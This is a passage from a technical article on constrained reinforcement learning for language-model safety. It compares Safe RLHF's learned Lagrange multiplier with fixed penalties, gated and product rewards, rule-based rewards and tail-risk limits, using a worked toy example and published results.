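| 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.376 | 0.561 | 2.44 | 0.62 |
| 0.447 | 0.110 | 0.520 | 0.370 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1.60 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.000 | 0.54 | −1.73 |

With a threshold of zero, the right weight on the cost term is about 0.447. The policy then favours B, which no value of $\beta$ could achieve without that term. It still gives C 37% of the time, because the negative costs of A and B offset C's positive cost in the average. A much higher weight makes the policy mostly refuse, because A, the refusal, has the lowest cost.

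At the solution, a small increase in the threshold improves the best achievable objective by about $\lambda$ times the increase. Here, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 would improve it by about 0.04.

Finding the price is a search over a single number, because average cost always moves in the same direction:

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[C] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(C \mid x)\big].$$

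The variance is over the policy's responses to one prompt. When those responses differ in cost, raising $\lambda$ shifts probability towards the ones with lower cost. If they all have the same cost, as might happen when the prompt asks for a bread recipe, $\lambda$ cancels out and the policy for that prompt doesn't change.

The simplest search raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the violation and never lets it go below zero:

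$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[C] - d)\big).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.2, the multiplier $\lambda$ in the example goes from 0 to 0.22, 0.33, 0.39 and 0.42, and settles at 0.447. This assumes that one can compute the best policy exactly for each value of $\lambda$, which is infeasible for a real language model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Safe RLHF instead alternates between small updates to the policy and small updates to $\lambda$.

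### One training step of Safe RLHF

At each training step, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a batch. The reward and cost models score each response at its last token. Dai and colleagues subtract half of the per-token KL penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost.

The next task is to work out which tokens deserve credit or blame. Critic networks learn to predict the final score from a partly written response. A token's *advantage* is, roughly, how much higher the outcome was than the critic expected. Each token gets two advantages, $\hat A_R$ for reward and $\hat A_C$ for cost, and apart from PPO's clipping the update changes the token's probability in proportion to

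$$\frac{\hat A_R - \lambda\, \hat A_C}{1+\lambda}.$$

In the locked-car example, the reference model has an average reward of 1.67 and an average cost of −0.33. If we treat each response as a single token and start from $\lambda = 1$, as in the first round, the advantages are as follows.

| Response | Reward advantage | Cost advantage | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses | −1.67 | −1.67 | 0 |
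| B: lawful help | 0.33 | −0.67 | 0.5 |
| C: instructions fit for theft | 1.33 | 2.33 | −0.5 |

Plain RLHF would have pushed C up hardest. Here the update makes C less likely and B more likely.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps the weights on reward and cost adding up to 1, so that a large $\lambda$ doesn't cause large, unstable steps. With the split KL penalty, multiplying back by $1+\lambda$ shows that the policy is maximising $R - \lambda C$ with a KL coefficient of $\beta(1+\lambda)/2$, which equals $\beta$ only when $\lambda = 1$. The pull towards the reference model therefore gets stronger as $\lambda$ rises, and Safe RLHF solves a slightly different problem from the one in its equations.

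Then comes the multiplier. Dai and colleagues keep a moving average of recent costs, $\bar C$, and update the logarithm of $\lambda$:

$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C - d).$$

The logarithm keeps the multiplier $\lambda$ positive. Each update changes $\lambda$ by roughly $\alpha\lambda^2(\bar C - d)$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.01 and an average cost 1 above the threshold, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.01, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.0001. A multiplier that has fallen close to zero during a long safe stretch will therefore recover slowly when the cost goes up again.

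The policy also gets some supervised training on the Alpaca demonstrations at each step, to help it keep its general abilities.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, the newest model wrote responses, annotators judged them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on those judgments. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model and added the successful attacks to the prompt set. Each round's model became the reference model for the next, so the KL penalty kept Beaver-v3 close to Beaver-v2 rather than to the original Alpaca-7B.

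| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $d$ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of $\lambda$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

A threshold of −3 sets a safety margin below zero. Under the label terms of the cost model's loss, a response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of an unsafe label, compared with 50% at zero. But each round had its own cost model, so −3 may have meant something slightly different in the second and third rounds.

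People judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Helpfulness also improved. Dai and colleagues had people and GPT-4 compare pairs of models, then converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

| Gain of Beaver-v3 over Alpaca-7B | Judged by people | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +363.86 | +244.91 |
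| Harmlessness | +237.98 | +268.31 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of 364 points corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons, and a lead of 238 points to about 80%.

The models' scores also changed as expected from the method. Alpaca-7B's responses were split almost evenly between positive and negative costs. The first round shifted them towards lower costs, and the second removed many of the remaining unsafe ones. The third mostly raised the reward while keeping the cost low, as one would expect if the weight on cost falls once the policy meets the limit.

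This is a large improvement, and it was important that people measured it because the later cost models got about 15% of safety labels wrong. The improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier, since each round also added new labels and the last two added prompts aimed at the model's known weaknesses. The test set included a tenth of those attack prompts, along with questions written for the same 14 harm categories, so it mainly measures how well the model learned this team's standard of harm.

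Dai and colleagues list several limits of their work. They had no access to LLaMA's pretraining data, so they used the Alpaca demonstrations for the supervised part, and they lacked a large set of high-quality demonstrations. They trained only on single-turn conversations. They also note the method's high cost and think a deployed system should also check prompts and responses separately.

### When the two orders agree

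Choosing $\lambda$ first and the policy second is valid only if it gives the same answer as the original problem. In general, $\min_\lambda \max_\pi L$ is at least as large as $\max_\pi \min_\lambda L$, and any difference is called the *duality gap*. The gap is zero in the locked-car example. At $\lambda = 0.447$ the largest possible value of $L$ is 2.00, and the policy in the table, which meets the limit exactly, also achieves 2.00 (a reward of 2.15 minus a KL penalty of 0.15).

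Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that this holds for constrained decision processes in general, if the policy can be any distribution over actions. The rewards and costs must be bounded, and the problem must satisfy Slater's condition, which requires that some policy stay strictly within every limit. The proof shows that, for any two policies, there is a third whose expected reward and expected costs lie at any chosen point between theirs. The achievable combinations of reward and costs therefore form a convex set, so fixed weights on the costs can pick out the best point on its boundary.

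The result is easier to see for single responses from a language model. Expected reward and expected cost are linear in the probabilities of whole responses, and the KL penalty is convex in them, so the problem is already convex.

Slater's condition can fail in practice if a developer sets the cost limit too low. In the locked-car example, even a policy that always refuses has a cost of −2, so no policy could meet a limit of −3. The multiplier would rise forever and the policy would drift towards refusing every time. If the multiplier keeps rising, the limit may be too low for any policy to meet.

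Real policies are networks, which can represent only some distributions. Paternain and colleagues bound the damage. If the network can match any policy to within a total difference of $\epsilon$ in its action probabilities at every state, the value found by setting prices falls short of the true optimum by at most

$$\big(B_0 + \|\lambda\|_1 B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $B_0$ bounds the reward, $B$ bounds the constrained quantities, and $\lambda$ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter version of the problem. The errors can accumulate over steps, which is why the bound grows as the discount factor approaches 1. Safe RLHF has $\gamma = 1$, where this bound is infinite. One can avoid that by treating a whole response as one action, but then $\epsilon$ has to cover the distribution over whole texts.

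The result about algorithms also requires that training with a fixed Lagrange multiplier comes within some margin $\delta$ of the best policy the network can represent. Nobody knows $\epsilon$ or $\delta$ for a large language model. The theorem is good evidence that the Lagrangian approach has no built-in flaw, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular training run ends near the optimum.

### Why the last policy can be the wrong one

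Even the correct Lagrange multiplier doesn't always determine the optimal policy. In the locked-car example without the KL penalty, the optimal policy within the limit gives B two-thirds of the time and C one-third. But the policy that maximises $L$ always gives C when the multiplier is below 1/3, and always gives B when it is between 1/3 and 2. At the correct value of exactly 1/3, B and C are equally good, so every mixture of them maximises $L$. An algorithm searching for the optimum will therefore keep switching between always giving C, which breaks the limit, and always giving B, which is stricter than necessary.

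Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this happens in ordinary tasks. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another. With the correct Lagrange multipliers on these requirements, every policy scores the same. After 400,000 training episodes, the policy was still switching between staying in a region and leaving it. No single policy met the requirements, although the time spent in each region met them on average.

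To fix this, they train a policy that takes $\lambda$ as an input, and they keep updating $\lambda$ during use. A language model built this way would become stricter after a run of harmful answers and looser after a run of safe ones. That may suit a robot, but with a language model, one user's answer would depend on what earlier users had asked.

The KL penalty breaks ties between policies, so each fixed $\lambda$ has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with $\lambda$. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) uses an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, for the same purpose. But the updates aren't guaranteed to converge even when the solution is unique.

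Suppose the step size in the locked-car example is 2 instead of 0.2, with the KL penalty back in place. Starting from zero, $\lambda$ rises to 2.16. The best policy for this value of $\lambda$ refuses 54% of the time, almost never gives C, and has an average cost of −1.53. The next update would take $\lambda$ below zero, so it is reset to zero, and the cycle repeats forever. The average cost across the two policies is −0.23, which is within the limit. But a developer who stops training with the policy for $\lambda = 0$ deploys a model that gives C 71% of the time.

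Standard guarantees limit the average violation over the whole run. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at least $\eta(\mathbb{E}[C]-d)$, so after $T$ updates starting from $\lambda=0$, the average violation is at most $\lambda_T/(\eta T)$. If $\lambda$ stays bounded, this upper bound shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, even if individual policies exceed the limit.

In theory, one could deploy the average policy by saving every policy from the training run and picking one at random for each prompt. Lu and colleagues point out that this takes a lot of memory and that any one of the saved policies may exceed the cost limit by a wide margin. Averaging the networks' weights instead doesn't produce the average of their policies. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* raises the same difficulty as an objection to Lagrangian training of large models.

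Updating the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$ in small alternating steps creates a further problem, because each update responds to the other's previous value. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with a two-player problem in which one player maximises $xy$ and the other minimises it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. With a step size of $\alpha$, each simultaneous gradient update rotates the pair around the solution and multiplies its distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the pair is about 64% further away after 100 steps. The KL penalty dampens this motion for the policy but not for $\lambda$, because $L$ is linear in $\lambda$.

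One fix is to train the policy nearly to completion at each value of the Lagrange multiplier before changing it, but this takes a lot of compute for a language model. Lu and colleagues compare this approach with their own, which updates the policy only once per multiplier value, by counting the policy-gradient evaluations needed to bring the final policy within a given error. Halving the error takes roughly 4 times as many evaluations with the first approach and roughly 11 times as many with theirs. These results cover small problems with a separate entry for every state, and policies built on fixed features, but not neural networks.

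### Optimistic updates

Li, Ju and Shroff propose another solution, optimistic primal–dual training. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier. *Optimistic* methods update each one using a prediction of the other's next value. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) had already proved that such a method converges in constrained decision processes, and Li, Ju and Shroff adapt the idea to RLHF.

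Their algorithm keeps an actual policy and multiplier and a predicted version of each. Every iteration has four steps:

1. Predict the next policy, using the previous predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier, using the cost of the previous predicted policy.
3. Update the actual policy, using the new predicted multiplier.
4. Update the actual multiplier, using the cost of the new predicted policy.

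For language models they simplify this considerably. The policy update is ordinary PPO, and only the multiplier's update looks ahead. If $g_t$ is the current gradient for the multiplier, the algorithm uses

$$2g_t - g_{t-1} = g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1}).$$

The extra term is the latest change in the gradient. Ignoring the factor of $\lambda$ that comes from working with logarithms, suppose the average cost was 2 above the threshold at the last step and is 1 above it now. The ordinary update would raise $\lambda$ again, but the optimistic update leaves it unchanged because the cost is already falling fast enough to reach the threshold by the next step.

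Engineers have long used similar corrections. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2020 method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that uses a PID controller, the kind that keeps a thermostat from overshooting, to set the multiplier. The ordinary update accumulates past violations, which is the "I" (integral) part. The optimistic correction, summed over many steps, adds a term proportional to the current violation, which is the "P" (proportional) part. This similarity gives good reason to expect the practical version to reduce oscillation.

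The main theorem covers a policy that can be any distribution over responses. Writing $\hat\pi_t$ and $\hat\lambda_t$ for the actual policy and multiplier after $t$ iterations, and $\pi^*$ and $\lambda^*$ for the solution, it states that

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat\pi_t)\big] + \|\lambda^* - \hat\lambda_t\|^2 \le K\rho^{\,t-1}, \qquad 0<\rho<1,$$

for some constant $K$. The last policy itself converges, and its distance from the solution shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per iteration. The theorem assumes Slater's condition, bounded scores, suitable step sizes and a reference model that gives every possible response at least some minimum probability $p_{\min}$.

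For networks, Li, Ju and Shroff prove only that the last policy is near the best one the network can represent. They assume that every update lands within a fixed distance of an exact natural-gradient step, that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in log-probabilities, and that Slater's condition holds among the policies the network can represent. The remaining distance depends on the size of the update errors and on $p_{\min}$.

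Language models formally satisfy the assumption about $p_{\min}$, since they give every token some probability. But the minimum probability for a whole response is tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 1/10, has a probability of $10^{-100}$, and some real responses are far less likely. The guarantee for networks may therefore be too loose to be informative at this scale, and the case for the method rests more on experiments.

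Li, Ju and Shroff ran two experiments. The first had one prompt and two responses, and the limit allowed the more rewarding response at most 30% of the time. With the same step sizes, the ordinary updates kept oscillating while the optimistic ones converged. In the second experiment, they fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. The optimistic method met the limit and finished with a higher reward and better safety scores than the ordinary one.

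However, they deliberately chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. Compared with Dai and colleagues, they used a learning rate at least 12 times as high for $\lambda$ (0.5) and about five times as high for the policy. They also evaluated the results with the same kind of learned scores that guided training. The experiment shows that optimistic updates work better when settings are poorly tuned, which is useful because good settings take a lot of compute to find, but it doesn't show that these updates beat a well-tuned Safe RLHF run.

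### Models that also read images

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that answer questions about images. They found training much less stable than with text alone, and ordinary multiplier updates could make the model collapse. They therefore capped the multiplier, $\lambda$. Early in training, it rose quickly to the cap and stayed there while the policy became safer. It then oscillated while the cost stayed near the threshold, and finally fell to zero.

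They report improvements of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4o. Across three models and five test sets, the win rates against the starting model ranged from 53% to 85% for safety and from 58% to 87% for helpfulness, so both measures always improved, but by widely varying amounts.

Theoretical work also commonly caps the multiplier. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats the problem of Dai and colleagues as the standard form of constrained RLHF, keeps it below a fixed maximum. The cap may be lower than the multiplier needed to meet the limit. In the locked-car example, a cap of 0.3 would leave the average cost at 0.37, and further training would not bring it down to zero.

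Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found two other ways for the multiplier to fail, both with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO uses no critic. It samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. One failure arose on harmful prompts, where the reward was $1-p$ and $p$ was a scorer's estimate of the probability that the response gives harmful help. Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda p$ gives $1-(1+\lambda)p$, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor $1+\lambda$. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 without affecting the policy, and 10.2% of responses were harmful, compared with 8.9% when training with no limit.

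The cancellation is complete only because reward and cost measured the same thing on those prompts. With a separate helpfulness reward, as in Safe RLHF, a higher $\lambda$ would still change which response in a group scores best. Han fixed the problem by either leaving out the division or standardising reward and cost separately before weighting them.

The second failure comes from error in the scorer's average. If the scorer overstates a rate by $b$ and the limit is $\varepsilon$, a multiplier that settles between zero and its cap holds the true rate at $\varepsilon - b$. Han also limited refusals of harmless requests to 10%, but the scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so meeting the limit would have required a true refusal rate of −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, even though the policy refused only about 2% of harmless requests according to a judge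 model. The resulting pressure against refusing weakened the effect of the limit on harm.

Li, Ruan and Geng had found a similar problem with robots, where a cost model could rank outcomes well and still get their average cost wrong. Han corrected the scorer's average with labels from the judge model, using about 200 for each question the scorer answers. With both this correction and the cancellation fix, harmful responses fell to 4.8%, compared with 7.6% with the cancellation fix alone. Refusals on 100 held-out harmless requests rose from 1.3% under standard GRPO to 4.0%, but stayed at or below 2% on a larger set of 400.

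## Whether a constraint differs from a fixed penalty

Much of the trouble in training Safe RLHF comes from the multiplier, which can oscillate, overshoot or keep rising. A developer could avoid this with a fixed penalty, choosing one weight, $\nu$, in advance and training the policy on $R - \nu C$. If this leads to the same policy, adjusting the multiplier during training may not be worth the effort.

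### The sceptic's argument

The case for the fixed penalty has three steps:

1. At the solution of the constrained problem, the multiplier is just a number, $\lambda^*$.
2. The policy that maximises $R - \lambda^* C$, with the same KL penalty, is also the solution of the constrained problem.
3. So a constraint can't reach any policy that a well-chosen weight couldn't.

In the locked-car example with $\beta = 1$ and a threshold of zero, ordinary RLHF with the reward $R - 0.447\,C$ has the same best policy as the constrained problem.

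Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turned this argument into a method. They assume that some policy meets the limit with room to spare and that costs differ between responses to the same prompt. With the KL penalty, there is then no duality gap and the optimum is unique. They also show how to find the weight before training the policy. Since the best policy at each $\lambda$ has a known formula, so does the largest value of the Lagrangian:

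$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\,(C(x,y) - d)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right].$$

The right weight is the $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimises $D$. The inner average is over the reference model's responses, so one can sample those responses once, score them, and search for the minimum. In the locked-car example, $D(\lambda) = \log\big((e^{2\lambda} + e^{2+\lambda} + e^{3-2\lambda})/3\big)$, which is smallest at $\lambda = 0.447$.

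Huang and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF, using 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They chose eight target levels of safety relative to the reference model, computed a weight for each target, and fine-tuned a model with each weight. The measured changes in safety were close to the predicted ones. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, their models had the best trade-off between helpfulness and safety of the models compared, including Beaver-v1.

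This is good evidence for the sceptic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the weight, because Huang and colleagues also replaced PPO with supervised training on pairs of responses.

### When the weighted sum has a different optimum

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, reject the second step for deep learning in general, because its problems are usually not convex. Their counterexample minimises $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the solution is $x = \pi/6$. The penalised version minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$, and no value of $c$ gives that solution. Any $c$ below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and any $c$ above 1 gives $x = 0$, which is stricter than necessary.

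The counterexample is weaker for language models because they can randomise. Choosing $\pi/2$ half the time and 0 the other half gives an average sine of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average cosine of 0.5, which is better than 0.87. Mixing policies this way also closes the duality gap in constrained decision processes.

A real network can't represent every mixture, so some gap may remain, as Paternain and colleagues showed when they bounded its size. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under constraints, proves a similar bound.

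Ties are a more serious problem. In the locked-car example without the KL penalty, B, C and every mixture of them score the same at the correct weight, but only some of the mixtures meet the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constraints can specify tasks that no fixed weights can specify.

The KL penalty breaks these ties, so the objection doesn't strictly apply to RLHF. But if the penalty is weak, a small error in the weight can still change the policy a lot, as in the locked-car example.

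| Fixed weight | Average cost with $\beta = 1$ | Average cost with $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | −0.64 |
| Weight that gives a cost of zero | 0.447 | 0.356 |

Dai and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$. At that value, the correct weight exists, as the sceptic says, but it would have to be set almost exactly. Real training probably requires less precision, because different prompts switch from unsafe to safe responses at different weights, so the average over all prompts changes more gradually.

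### When the policy and the prompts change

The second step also compares optimal policies, but real training stops before the policy reaches the optimum. Dai and colleagues trained for three or four epochs (passes through the prompts) per round. A multiplier can be high while the policy is still harmful and fall later, so the policy follows a different path than it would under a fixed weight. Two runs with the same optimum can therefore produce different policies if they stop before converging. A sceptic could reproduce the multiplier's path with a schedule of weights, but would have to choose all of them in advance.

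The best policy for one prompt depends on the other prompts under a limit on average cost, but not under a fixed weight. Suppose half the prompts in the locked-car example are replaced by requests for bread recipes, and every recipe has a cost of −2. With $\beta = 1$ and no penalty, the average cost is now −0.46, which is within the limit, so the multiplier falls to zero. The model then gives instructions fit for theft in 71% of its answers to the car question, up from 37%. With a weight fixed at 0.447, the figure would have stayed at 37%.

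A shift towards dangerous prompts has the opposite effect. With a fixed weight, the average cost goes over the limit, whereas the multiplier rises to bring it back. The multiplier is better if the developer cares more about the overall average, and the fixed weight is better if consistent treatment of each prompt matters more.

*Preference Orchestrator* (2025) argues against using one weight for every prompt. If each prompt has its own best weight, the loss from using a single weight is at least proportional to the average squared distance between that weight and the best ones. This supports adapting the weight to the prompt, but it doesn't favour Safe RLHF over a fixed penalty, since Safe RLHF also applies the same multiplier to all prompts at any moment.

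### The test of seven fixed weights

To compare Safe RLHF with fixed penalties, Dai and colleagues trained policies on $R - \nu C$ with penalty weights $\nu$ of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each policy with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights and the three highest improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved less than Safe RLHF.

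This doesn't refute the sceptic, who claims only that some weight works. In the locked-car example with $\beta = 0.1$, the correct weight is 0.356, which falls in the fiftyfold gap between 0.01 and 0.5. With a weight of 0.01, the policy would almost always give C, and with 0.5 or 1 it would almost always give B. At 2 it would refuse half the time, and from 5 upwards it would always refuse. Of the seven weights, 0.01 breaks the limit and the other six are stricter than necessary.

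A sharper test would train a new policy with the weight fixed from the start at the value where the multiplier settled. It would also have to match the strength of the KL penalty, because Safe RLHF divides its training signal by $1 + \lambda$ and the formula for the fixed penalty has no such division. With a weight of 100, the cost would far outweigh a KL penalty of ordinary size, so that run may have done badly partly because the penalty was too weak to keep the policy near the reference model.

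In the test, seven reasonable guesses at a fixed weight did worse than a run that adjusted the weight automatically. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* reports the same difficulty with a penalty that applies only to cost above a limit. A fixed weight of 30 kept every response in the safe region but pushed many to low rewards.

### What remains in the constraint's favour

A learned multiplier is easier to tune than a fixed penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier to be as accurate as possible while giving one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for a learned multiplier.

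None of the fixed weights came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest weights gave an average probability of 54% or less, and the six largest gave 75% or more. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target. Accuracy in those runs was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. The classifier also trains in about five seconds, so the experiment avoids most of the difficulties of using multipliers in language models.

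The other advantage is that the developer sets the threshold in units of cost, so others can check whether the model meets it. A weight of 2, by contrast, has no meaning until one knows the scales of the reward and the cost. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a threshold makes developers more accountable, because raising it visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a weight can look like routine tuning.

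This argument is strongest for quantities with natural units, such as a memory budget. A learned cost has no natural units, so a threshold of −3 can't be read as a violation rate, and its meaning can change whenever the developer trains a new cost model. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that penalties suit soft preferences with no clear threshold, and that a model can meet a limit in training but break it on new data.

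A developer can state a limit without using a multiplier that changes during training. With the method of Huang and colleagues, the developer chooses the limit, computes the weight, trains with that weight fixed, and checks the resulting cost. The sceptic is therefore largely right about which policies are reachable, but a developer who picks a fixed weight without reference to a limit has to guess what cost it will produce.

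### Gates and products

Helpfulness and safety can also be combined by rules other than addition. To compare the rules in the locked-car example, let helpfulness be $h = R/3$ and safety be $s = \sigma(-C)$, so both lie between 0 and 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Gate, ordinary prompt | Gate, safety prompt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| B: lawful help | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
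| C: instructions fit for theft | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Meta used a gate for Llama 2 in 2023. The policy normally received the helpfulness score, but it received the safety score instead if that score was below 0.15 or if Meta had tagged the prompt as safety-related. B scores highest on an ordinary prompt, but the refusal scores highest on a tagged one because helpfulness no longer counts.

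The gate also makes the final score jump at its threshold. If the safety model scored C at 0.16 instead of 0.12, C's final score on an ordinary prompt would rise from 0.12 to 1, the highest of the three. A small scoring error can reverse the ranking.

A reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety has no jump. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used such a reward, $r = h \cdot s$, to train GPT-5. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score $h$ can reflect either doing what the user asked or helping indirectly, such as by explaining a refusal and offering safer alternatives, so a good refusal can still earn a high reward.

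The stated aim is to "maximize helpfulness while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the product sets no limit that the policy must meet. If C had a safety score of 0.5, its product would be 0.50, just above B's 0.49, so a borderline violation can still score higher if it is helpful enough.

Before this stage, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that redirects the user. OpenAI also changed the policy so that questions about how car thieves work, for instance, can now get a broad overview of commonly known methods.

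Yuan and colleagues compared this approach with training that teaches a model either to comply or to refuse. One comparison used two models that differed only in their safety training. The other used GPT-5 Thinking and the older o3, which differ in many ways. External reviewers judged responses to 2,000 prompts on topics related to illicit behaviour. They applied their own standards of safety and weren't shown OpenAI's content policy.

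| Comparison | Training | Responses judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Comply or refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Matched models | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Comply or refuse | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. These are substantial gains over training a model to comply or refuse. But Yuan and colleagues didn't test a weighted sum or a learned multiplier, so we can't conclude that a product works better than either.

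### Rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), also from OpenAI, starts from written rules instead of a single safety score. Developers break the content policy into propositions about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgemental language" or "contains disallowed content". They also specify how responses should rank. When the model should refuse a request, a brief and polite refusal ranks highest, each undesirable quality lowers the rank, and responses with disallowed content rank lowest. Developers then fit weights on the propositions to reproduce these rankings, and combine the resulting safety reward with a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

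Suppose the fitted weights in the locked-car example are −4 for instructions usable for theft and +0.5 for suggesting a lawful alternative. Adding them to the helpfulness rewards gives 0 for A, 2.5 for B and −1 for C. This is a fixed penalty with several terms. It lets a developer see which rule changed a score and revise that rule without collecting new human labels.

### What laboratories report using

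OpenAI's account of GPT-5 describes the product of helpfulness and safety, which Yuan and colleagues contrast with the Lagrangian constraint of Safe RLHF. They also discuss Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By their account, Anthropic balanced the two aims implicitly by training the model to prefer responses that both comply with the company's policy and are more helpful.

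Neither account describes an explicit limit with a learned multiplier. We can't conclude from two accounts that no laboratory uses one, and both describe models from 2025, so they may not reflect how laboratories train models in 2026. The clearest published uses of learned multipliers for safety are still in research projects such as Safe RLHF.

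## Average safety and the safety of each response

Safe RLHF limits average cost, and a fixed penalty weight acts on the same average. In the locked-car example, the best policy with an average cost of zero still gives C, the instructions a thief could use, 37% of the time. This is possible because the negative costs of A and B offset the cost of C. A developer who finds 37% too high can tighten the limit on the average or limit something other than the average.

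### Four kinds of limit

In the table, $C$ is the cost of one response sampled from the policy, given a prompt sampled from the developer's mix.

| What the limit applies to | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ | The mean cost is at most $d$ |
| Violation rate | $P(C > d) \le \varepsilon$ | At most a share $\varepsilon$ of responses cost more than $d$ |
| Worst tail | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$ | The worst share $\alpha$ of responses cost at most $d$ on average |
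| Every response | $P(C \le d) = 1$ | No response costs more than $d$ |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a measure from finance. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the average cost of the worst tenth of responses. One can also write it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_t \Big\{ t + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - t,\, 0)\big] \Big\},$$

which is convenient because training can adjust $t$ together with the policy. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR equals the average cost. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches the highest cost the policy can produce.

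A policy that keeps the cost of every response at or below $d$ also keeps the average cost of its worst tail at or below $d$. If a policy meets this tail limit, its overall average cost is at most $d$, and fewer than a share $\alpha$ of its responses have a cost above $d$. *Saute RL* (2022) points out that a limit on every response is much stronger than a limit on the average or the tail.

Meeting a limit on the average cost doesn't guarantee meeting a limit on the violation rate, or vice versa. The policy that gives C 37% of the time meets a limit of zero on the average cost but exceeds any reasonable limit on the violation rate. Conversely, suppose there were a fourth response with a cost of 100, and a policy gave it 2% of the time and B otherwise. Only 2% of the policy's responses would be unsafe, but its average cost would be 1.02.

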